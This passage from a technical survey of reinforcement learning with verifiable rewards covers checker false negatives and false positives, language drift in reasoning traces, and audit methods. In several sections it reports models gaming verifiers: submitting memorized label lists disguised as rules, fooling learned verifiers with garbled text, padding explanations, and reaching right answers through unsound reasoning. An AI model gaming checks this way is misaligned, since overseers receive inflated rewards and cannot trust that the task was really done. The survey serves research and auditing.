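| Text normalizer from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | 0% | spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Reference checker: text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 12.7% | unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% | spaces and punctuation (93%) |
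| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% | spaces and punctuation (74%) |

An earlier guide from Hugging Face reported that a standard checker accepts only about 94% of its own labels, and attributed the rejections to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. In Xin's audit, much simpler things caused most of the failures. Both settings of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same answer followed by a period.

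The 93% figure partly reflects the choice of rewrites, because changes to spaces and punctuation made up half of the tests for that setting. The checker rejected 37.2% of those changes and 37.5% of the rewrites of sets, but the audit contained only 634 rewrites of sets. Problems that often have sets as answers would produce a different mix of failures.

The ranking in the table is also less reliable than it looks. Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the four percentages come from somewhat different tests. About two fifths of the labels were synthetic. Without them, the DeepSeekMath normalizer falls from 95.2% to 87.8%, slightly behind the reference checker at 88.3%. Math-Verify's plain-expression setting remains far behind the others, at 57.5%.

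The reference checker never rejected an equivalent answer when it returned a verdict, but it returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Xin counts these cases separately because they need a different fix. The distinction may make no difference to the policy, since a training script that gives no reward when the checker crashes would still penalize those correct answers.

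### Wrong answers above 10,000

Xin also added one to whole-number labels and tested whether each checker accepted the result. Three checkers rejected all of these wrong answers. The reference checker rejected all 1,081 answers whose label was below 10,000 but accepted all 206 whose label was 10,000 or more.

The cause is its numerical comparison, which accepts an answer $a$ for a label $g$ when

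$$\frac{|a-g|}{|g|}\le 10^{-4}.$$

For a label of 10,000, an error of 1 is 0.01%, exactly at the limit. For a label of 1,000,000, the checker accepts every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100, and 200 of these are wrong. A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but not for counting problems, where being off by one is a common mistake. Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix this.

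The false positive rate averages 16% over all 1,287 tests, but it is lower for small answers and higher for large ones. The reward trains a policy to count correctly when the answer is small, but when the answer is large, a policy that always counts one too many gets the same reward as one that counts correctly.

### Errors on real responses

Models don't produce all of Xin's rewrites equally often, so the audit doesn't show how often a checker errs in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on actual responses to questions from four training datasets. GPT-4o judged which responses were right, and it agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000.

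When a checker accepted a response, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of correct responses on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They missed equivalences that depend on context, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose written answers are more complicated.

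Cai and colleagues cite a larger figure, from an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were right. This is a share of the rejections, not of the right responses, and it depends on how often the policy is right. If 800 of 1,000 responses are right and the checker accepts 86% of those, it rejects 112 right responses along with the 200 wrong ones. Right responses then make up 36% of the rejections, although the false negative rate is only 14%.

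Huang and colleagues also had a small language model recheck the responses that the rules rejected. Training with this combined checker raised the policy's average benchmark score to 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. They then tried a verifier model with extra training. It was more accurate on a fixed set of responses but easier to fool during reinforcement learning, where the policy found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. In separate tests, even empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that write out their reasoning.

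Rule-based checkers therefore seem to produce few false positives on ordinary responses when only the final answer has to be right. False positives are more common if the reasoning also has to be sound.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give an example from a small Llama model they trained with RLVR. In a word problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has two fewer. The model's trace contains the equation "2 - 25 = 23". The final answer, 23, is right, so this response gets the same reward as one that writes "25 - 2 = 23".

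Right answers with unsound reasoning can be common on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, a 2025 study of models trained on outcome rewards, people checked the models' reasoning on 146 olympiad-style problems. Of the 117 right answers, only 58 (49.6%) had sound reasoning. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the 13 right answers did.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar gap on a 2024 mathematics competition. It tested a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers and counted how many problems the model solved within a given number of attempts. The count was much lower when it included only solutions with sound reasoning, and it leveled off near 64 attempts. Both studies are from 2025, so their rates may not hold for current models.

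These results don't prove that the reward caused the bad reasoning, because models also reason badly before RLVR. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared rewards for a half-billion-parameter model. The model's reasoning traces scored 0.40 for validity when the reward depended only on the final answer, and 0.60 when 90% of it came from the steps. Rewarding only the steps often produced contradictions, which suggests that step rewards can favor steps that look plausible but are inconsistent with each other. Larger models would avoid many of this model's errors, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its magnitude.

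### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early example of unchecked text in traces is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. It led the team to reward DeepSeek-R1 for the share of words in the target language. The 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo and colleagues, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Without it, the mixing gradually got worse during training. With it, the traces stayed in one language, math scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly.

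Mixing languages may be harmless in itself, since bilingual people do it too. The language reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct or coherent. The false line "2 - 25 = 23" would not lower it, and neither would a trace of English words that made no sense together.

### What the drift theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller study a broader change that they call language drift, in which a model's traces move away from ordinary human language. They define it as the average KL divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the policy writes:

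$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))].$$

Here $P_{\text{human}}$ is a distribution over both the trace and the answer. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Because the human distribution comes first, drift is large when the policy almost never writes something that people write fairly often, and infinite when the policy gives it zero probability.

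Their first theorem is that outcome-only reward puts no upper limit on drift. To prove it, they construct a policy that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the most likely right answer. As they mix more of this policy into the starting model, the expected reward never falls and the drift grows without limit.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written-out solutions. This training penalizes the model for giving low probability to any part of a solution, including the reasoning, so the model's loss would rise if it stopped writing similar solutions. If the loss never rises above its starting value during a run, the model can therefore drift only a finite amount.

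These theorems describe the maximum drift that each kind of training allows, not the drift to expect. The limit for fine-tuning could be very high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a fine-tuning run might drift more than an RLVR run on the same task. The fine-tuning proof also treats the training data as a distribution that gives some probability to every possible text, while a real dataset is a finite list of solutions. The reward permits the policy in the first proof, but the theorem doesn't show that RLVR training would find it. Reinforcement learning often stays close to the starting model, for reasons that the next section explains.

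According to the third theorem, for every limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that developers can't keep traces readable without giving up some performance. The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because its measure of drift includes the answer as well as the trace.

The baker problem shows why this matters. Suppose people get it wrong 5% of the time, and a policy writes exactly as they do except that it makes fewer mistakes. When it gives a right answer, its reasoning looks just like the reasoning of people who got it right, and the same goes for wrong answers. If the policy errs with probability $e$, its drift is

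$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{1-e}+0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{e}.$$

| Policy's error rate | Drift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 |
| one in a million | 0.49 |
| 0 | infinite |

Every trace in this example is readable, yet the drift grows to infinity as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. Limiting the drift to 0.5 would lose only about one right answer in a million. The theorem guarantees that a limit lowers accuracy, but the reduction can be negligible.

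Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people mostly fail to solve, a policy with human-like traces would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so the words in its traces would no longer have their usual meaning. But a policy could also write the kind of correct solution that only a few people find. Such solutions are rare among people, so this would count as drift in the traces, but anyone able to follow the mathematics could still read them.

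The theorem may still apply to some real tasks, where the most effective traces are hard to read. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), which found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages and that removing them considerably lowered performance. Only experiments can show how large this trade-off is, and Sullivan and Koller's did not test it.

### Thirty runs on word problems

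They tested whether RLVR makes traces harder to follow than fine-tuning does. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with both methods on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They used five seeds for each model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

Nobody can compute the divergence from human language directly, so the researchers measured legibility. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to 90% of its length, and gave the pieces to three other small language models. Without seeing the question, these readers had to guess which answer the trace was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer submitted by the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were models of the same type with the same kind of training but different seeds.

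The last two columns of the table show the area between the legibility curves for RLVR and fine-tuning. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility to outside readers | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
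| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

For Llama and Gemma, RLVR traces were harder to follow than traces from fine-tuned models, even for sibling runs. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate, so Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison with earlier fine-tuned versions that roughly matched the RLVR models' accuracy. The differences remained, at −0.28 for Llama and −0.18 for Gemma. The sibling runs' difficulty suggests that each run developed its own way of writing. The reward doesn't check for this kind of difference, which retraining with several seeds is meant to find.

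Qwen's traces were about as legible to outside readers after RLVR as after fine-tuning, and more legible to sibling runs. Sullivan and Koller suggest this is because Qwen could already solve these problems. The untrained models tended to answer the question and then add new questions of their own, but the checker scored only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time before training. In another 41% of cases, its first answer was right but a later one replaced it. About two thirds of its gain from RLVR could therefore come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and on this account their new way of writing was a side effect.

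This is plausible, but the evidence for it is one exception among three models, Qwen, which also differs from the other two in size and training data. The outside readers were weak models, with at most about a billion parameters, so a trace that confused them might be clear to a person. Most of the RLVR traces in the paper are readable, though wordy and sometimes confused. In one, the model calls the $100 price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". The results cover a single dataset and show a difference between training methods, not that the traces are impossible to understand.

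The traces did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the model became less likely to give its original answer. Changes in the language of traces therefore matter more than changes in, say, a program's comments, because people read traces hoping to learn how the model reached its answer.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

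In some tasks, the answer should be a rule that applies beyond the given examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. A model is given descriptions of several trains, along with whether each goes east or west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference. In a simple version, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car."

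The usual checker applies the submitted rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels. It also accepts statements such as "train 0 goes east," which repeat a label without explaining it. Some models submitted plain lists of such statements. GPT-5 also submitted a list disguised as a rule, under which a train goes east if it has any of certain individually named cars.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but kept their properties, so that train 0 became t1 and its red car remained red. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, because the renamed puzzle has the same logical structure. The rule about red cars still works, but both kinds of list fail because the names in them no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the check on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one.

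On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 used 4 shortcuts and GPT-5 nano used 368. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano solved 3% under the stricter check, while the ordinary checker would have given it about 77%. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and just over 80 at high.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR used shortcuts. They conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison can't establish that RLVR causes it. They could only presume how OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models, and GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts. Two openly documented Olmo 3 models were trained with RLVR and used no shortcuts, though a later version with longer RLVR training used 13.

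A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on these puzzles, one with the ordinary checker and one with renaming. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept climbing while the stricter one leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

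Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. In the two-train example, the rule "a train goes east if it has no blue car" passes both checks because renaming doesn't change the colors. Testing whether a model's rule depends on red cars or on the absence of blue ones would require another train, such as one with a green car.

### A task with known reasons

No program can list every good reason for a math answer, so the studies of reasoning described so far relied on people or models to judge it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can list every good reason for an answer. The task uses authorization policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block requests. Ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, describe each request. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, and a program can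 check them all to find exactly which features determined a decision.

The model has to explain why a request was allowed or blocked. Suppose the rules block a request because it sends secret data to an outside address. An explanation that names only these two features gets full marks. One that names all ten features scores 0.33 on the study's main measure, which combines precision and completeness, because only two of the ten are relevant.

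The researchers then tested a verifier that checks only whether the explanation states the right decision, as an answer checker would. Its selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher (counting ties as half), was 0.504. On a second set of 14 real policies, the error was 0.488. The verifier did about as well as chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

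This result follows almost directly from the design, because the verifier gives the same score to any two explanations that state the right decision, and every tie counts as half an error. The training experiments are more informative. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against different verifiers and also scored every response with the exact verifier. Training on the exact score raised faithfulness from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Faithfulness ended at 0.714 with the outcome-only verifier, not clearly different from the start.

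The outcome-only verifier gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 training steps, because the model nearly always stated the right decision and all the responses in a group earned the same reward. The explanations could still change, however. In a replication with different software, one outcome-only run finished 0.094 below a comparable run with the exact reward, while its outcome score remained almost perfect.

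Checking more of the explanation did not necessarily make it more faithful. One verifier rewarded explanations that named enough features to determine the decision and did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while faithfulness fell to 0.667, lower than with the outcome-only verifier.

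Solving a math problem differs from explaining an access decision because a bad step in the math often leads to a wrong answer, which lowers the reward. Math training resembles this experiment more closely the more often a policy can reach the right answer without sound reasoning.

### How to audit a checker

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors, so an audit needs information that the reward doesn't contain. This information is easy to produce for the answer, but someone has to read the reasoning to produce it for the reasoning.

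To test whether a checker accepts correct answers, an evaluator can take a sample of labels, write each one in every form a model might plausibly use, and run the checker on them. The evaluator should report rejections and crashes separately for each form, along with the checker's version and settings, because two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of Xin's equivalent answers. The results should then be weighted by how often the policy uses each form. Checking a random sample of real rejections helps with this weighting. Cai and colleagues check rejections during training by sending some of the rejected responses to a small language model.

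A tester can **change the value** of the labels to produce wrong answers by adding one, changing the sign, moving the decimal point or offering several answers at once. The labels need to vary widely in size, because a test that used only labels below 10,000 would not have revealed the reference checker's fault. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for a verifier's faults in this way before training, so that no policy has learned to rely on them.

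For the baker problem, suppose the checker recognizes digits and decimal points but not minus signs or fractions, and compares the last number with 16:

| Final line of the response | What the checker reads | Verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 | 16.0 | accept | none |
| 16 of the 36 rolls remain | 36 | reject | false negative |
| 17 | 17 | reject | none |
| −16 | 16 | accept | false positive |
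| 1/16 | 16 | accept | false positive |
| 56 or 16 | 16 | accept | false positive |

People can check the reasoning in a random sample of responses that earned full reward, after agreeing on what counts as a flaw. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language-model judge instructed to find the earliest invalid or unsupported step, even if the final answer is right. A judge like this can check many more responses than people can, but only a comparison with human readings will show how far to trust it.

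*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses another test, in which a second model predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning. This shows whether the reasoning leads to the answer, but a capable second model might solve the problem without using the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller avoided that by hiding the question, but a trace could then count as legible even if it led their readers to a wrong answer.

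A random sample of 100 traces is enough for a rough estimate. If 20 are flawed, the 95% interval for the true share is about 13% to 29%. If none are, the true share could still be as high as 3%. Easy and hard problems need separate samples, because models are more likely to take shortcuts on the hard ones.

The checker needs a new audit only when someone changes it or the kinds of answers it must handle, but the traces need auditing at several points during training. In the train puzzles, the two rewards moved together for the first 250 steps, so a sample from step 200 would probably have looked fine.

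## Working out which equally rewarded policy training returns

The tests for `dedupe` give the same reward to a policy that always writes program A and to one that always writes program C, so the reward can't explain why training returns one instead of the other. The explanation has to come from the starting model, the prompts and the update rule. Developers know all of these before training begins, so they can predict some unchecked behavior without waiting for an audit.

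### The closest policy that always passes

Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ passes on a prompt $x$ with probability $p$. Many policies always pass on that prompt, and the one that differs least from $\pi_0$ is a natural reference point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) derives this policy.

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x,\text{pass})$ be the distribution of the starting model's passing responses. For any accepted response, $\pi_0(y \mid x)=p\,\pi_0(y \mid x,\text{pass})$. A policy $\pi$ that always passes gives probability only to accepted responses, so its KL divergence from the starting model, in bits, is

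$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y\in A_x}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p\,\pi_0(y\mid x,\text{pass})}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,\text{pass})\big).$$

The term $\log_2(1/p)$ is the same for every policy that always passes. The remaining divergence is zero if $\pi$ has the same distribution as the starting model's passing responses and positive otherwise. The closest policy that always passes is therefore the starting model conditioned on success, at a distance of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. This distance is 2 bits for a pass rate of 25% and about 10 bits for a pass rate of one in a thousand.

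The policy from the earlier entropy example passes on `dedupe` 40% of the time. Here it is beside four policies that always pass:

| | Starting model | Closest | Never C | Always A | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 20% | 50% | 57.1% | 100% | 0 |
| Program B | 10% | 25% | 28.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Program C | 5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Program D | 5% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Failing programs | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
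| Distance (bits) | 0 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 2.32 | 4.32 |

The closest policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for the passing programs, so A is still twice as common as B and four times as common as C. But C, which wrongly sorts the list, now appears in 12.5% of responses instead of 5%, because no failing programs are left. Its share of the passing programs hasn't changed. A policy that never writes C is only 0.19 bits further from the starting model, but the reward doesn't favor it.

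A KL penalty leads to the same mix. The exact optimum of the penalized objective multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the proportions among them don't change.

### How close training comes

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning tends toward such nearby solutions even without a KL penalty, a tendency they call RL's Razor. They attribute it to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just written. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses from another source, which can pull the model toward solutions it would rarely have written.

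To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on math, science questions and tool use. As the models improved on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost much of theirs. They also compared four training methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model than the two that used a fixed set of responses. Whether a method penalized wrong responses made little difference.

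They also built a small task with many equally good answers. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so "8" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Across training methods, the network's distance from its starting point explained nearly all the variation in how much it forgot about another task ($R^2=0.96$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes this figure, but the fit was weaker in the language models ($R^2=0.71$). The networks trained with reinforcement learning also forgot more than one fine-tuned on labels from the always-correct policy closest to the starting point, which suggests that reinforcement learning came near that policy without reaching it.

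These experiments measured overall distance and forgetting, but they did not test the prediction that matters for unchecked behavior, which is that the mix of accepted responses stays the same.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that training converges to the closest always-passing policy, though they note that neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. The proof treats each update as a complete fit to the policy's own passing responses, whereas a real update is one small step toward that fit. They extend the result to imperfect fits whose errors add up to a finite total, but this extension can't hold in general. If the first fit spread its probability evenly over programs A to D, the error would be only 0.25 bits, but perfect fits from then on would preserve the even split and never restore the original proportions.

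### Why common solutions can gain ground

A small calculation shows how single steps can change the mix. Imagine a policy that stores one adjustable score for each program and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and rescaling them. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the score of program $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-J\big).$$

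With $J=0.4$, program A's score rises by $0.2\times0.6=0.12$ for a step of size 1, while C's rises by $0.05\times0.6=0.03$. The ratio of A to C goes from 4 to about 4.4. Both programs earn the same reward, but A is reinforced more because it appears more often. A real network shares its parameters among all responses, so the proportions of its responses can also change in other ways.

Lee and colleagues' counts of solution approaches provide a test on real models. The counts cover only correct solutions, so the always-passing policy closest to the model before training would have the same count as that model. The table compares the earlier GRPO figures with those for other methods, again as the average number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions.

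| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO, which rewards dissimilar text embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, rewarding varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, rewarding varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every RLVR method reduced the number of approaches in both models, including the three meant to preserve variety. With DIVER's reward for varied wording, 80.6% of the increase in text variety during the later part of training came from different write-ups of the same approach.

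This is good evidence that training moves beyond the closest always-passing policy, though it comes from two small models and a selected set of problems. It fits the calculation above but doesn't prove that the calculation explains why common solutions became more frequent. An approach that succeeds on many other problems could also spread to a problem where it has no advantage, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

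The loss matters in practice. Lee and colleagues gave three other models equally large sets of candidate solutions, and the models produced better final answers from sets that covered more approaches.

### How an unchecked feature gains probability

The examples so far have compared responses that all pass. When some responses fail, training can also make a feature that the verifier ignores more common, because the feature tends to appear in responses that pass.

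For example, a model trained with GRPO might generate a group of eight responses to a coding task where either of two libraries would work. Six responses pass, four using library A and two using library B. Both failing responses use library B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives each passing response an advantage of +0.577 and each failing one −1.732.

| | Passing responses | Failing responses | Total advantage |
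|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 4 × 0.577 | none | +2.31 |
| Library B | 2 × 0.577 | 2 × (−1.732) | −2.31 |

The update therefore makes library A more likely and library B less likely, although the verifier never checks which library a program uses. For any feature $f$, the total is

$$\sum_{i\,\text{with}\,f}A_i=\frac{n_f\,(p_f-\bar p)}{\sigma},$$

where $n_f$ is the number of responses with the feature, $p_f$ is their pass rate, $\bar p$ is the pass rate of the whole group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The total is only a rough guide to how much a feature's probability will change, because the size of that change also depends on the network.

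The closest always-passing policy gives a more definite prediction. By Bayes' rule, the feature's share after conditioning on success is

$$\Pr(f\mid\text{pass})=\Pr(f)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid f)}{\Pr(\text{pass})}.$$

If the eight responses were representative, library A's share would rise from 50% to $0.5\times1/0.75=67\%$. Any increase beyond that would need another explanation.

Library B might have caused the failures, perhaps because the test machine had an outdated version of it. Or the model might use B mainly when it imitates older code, which also tends to mishandle empty lists. The training update is the same in both cases, so a correlation between using B and failing is enough to make the model use B less.

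GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't reinforce a library just because the library is more common on easy prompts, where pass rates are high. It reinforces the library only if using it correlates with passing among responses to a single prompt, which requires some of those responses to pass and others to fail.

### Chance and real correlation

One group of eight is too small to show that library A is better. Suppose the choice of library has no effect on success, and every group again has four responses with each library and two failures. By chance, both failures would use library B in 21% of groups, giving library A a total of +2.31, and both would use library A in another 21%, giving it −2.31. In the remaining 57%, each library would have one failure and both totals would be zero.

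These chance pushes average out over many groups, but the push from a real correlation doesn't. If programs with library A passed 80% of the time and those with library B passed 70% of the time, library A would receive +0.46 per group on average. The table shows how the totals for library A would grow if the policy's habits stayed fixed.

| Groups | Typical size of the total from chance alone | Average total from the real correlation |
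|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±4.8 | +4.6 |
| 100 | ±15 | +46 |
| 1,000 | ±48 | +460 |

The total from the real correlation is indistinguishable from the chance total after ten groups, but almost ten times as large as the typical chance total after a thousand. The chance total still does not shrink, and the reward does not move the policy back if chance has shifted it toward one library. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds can therefore end with somewhat different habits, and retraining measures this variation.

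An attacker could also create a correlation deliberately, as the next section discusses.

### Gains from random rewards

If a coin toss decides every reward, no feature of a response has a real correlation with passing. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such training can still produce more than the random drift one would expect. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized for mathematics and was trained with GRPO. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

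| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The share of responses containing Python code changed along with the scores, although the reward did not check for code. With random rewards, it rose from 65% before training to an eventual 95.6%, though the model could not run the code and had to guess its output. Writing code helped this model, which was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and in only 28% or 35% of those without (the paper gives both figures). Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points.

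Random rewards did little or nothing for the Llama and OLMo models. With correct rewards, the Qwen model also wrote more code at first, but later wrote less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the gains from random rewards come from GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but a word at 90% can never reach it, because it would be at 108%. Clipping can therefore hold back increases for rare words more than for common ones, which favors the words the model already tends to produce. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, and results varied greatly between seeds.

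Later work offers other explanations, one of which is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on meaningless rewards leads the model to retrieve memorized answers. In Shao and colleagues' own results, the gains nearly disappeared on a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than the one for correct answers changed scores on that competition by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

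*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model instead, arguing that the clipping effect is too small to explain them and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. The paper also warns that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to prompt wording. Part of a gain can therefore come from a poor prompt that made the starting score too low.

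### Tests of the competing explanations

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of response quality. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from soon after the start of a more specialized stage. They ran each combination 16 times.

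When trained on responses from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version gained 0.6. When trained on responses from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. Better responses helped both models, but the later version learned more from identical data, so response quality can't be the whole explanation. Memorization can't be the whole explanation either, because the team had generated the arithmetic problems itself.

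The prompts mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%.

The largest gains come from the luckiest runs. Across twelve versions from the specialized stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gains must come from the update rule, luck, and what the model and its prompts already contain. The model might only be writing out its answers more reliably.

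The range of prompts also seems to affect the outcome. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave the Qwen math model random rewards on 100 math prompts, and its math scores rose. On 10,000 varied prompts, one math score barely improved and another fell. A newer OLMo model's measured abilities all collapsed when it was trained on the varied prompts. When it was trained on the 100 math prompts, its accuracy on school word problems fell from 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions barely changed. The narrow set was also much smaller, so the model saw each prompt more often, and the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a narrow subject.

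No single explanation covers all these results. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings. The studies agree that the starting model strongly influences what training returns. Shao and colleagues' results also show that a feature can become much more common even if its real correlation with the reward is zero.

### Behaviors the starting model almost never produces

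The starting model also limits which policies training can reach. The formula for the closest always-passing policy works for any pass rate above zero, but training has to sample a passing response before it can reinforce one. Clay and colleagues measured this by rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model only when it wrote a particular movie quote. The unmodified model wrote the quote 0.48% of the time, and training raised this to 10%. When fine-tuning had first raised the rate to 14%, the same training brought it to 98.7%. When fine-tuning had instead suppressed the quote, the model never produced it.

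Partial credit can overcome this limit. A larger Qwen model solved one competition problem 3.9% of the time, and rewarding only the final answer raised the rate to 10.2%. Adding rewards for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The result comes from a single problem with specially written steps, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training.

The same limit applies to unwanted behavior. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy can't learn to exploit a verifier's error if it can't produce a response that fools the verifier. So a behavior that is very rare at the start of training is less likely to spread under an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, unless something correlated with it becomes common first.

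### When reward rises and correctness falls

Wrong responses that the verifier accepts are a particularly important case. Moya and colleagues write $p$ for the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the probability of a correct one is $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness changes at the rate

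$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q.$$

Correctness therefore falls while reward rises if $p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p>0$. This means that the growing share of errors among accepted responses reduces the number of correct ones faster than the rising pass rate increases it.

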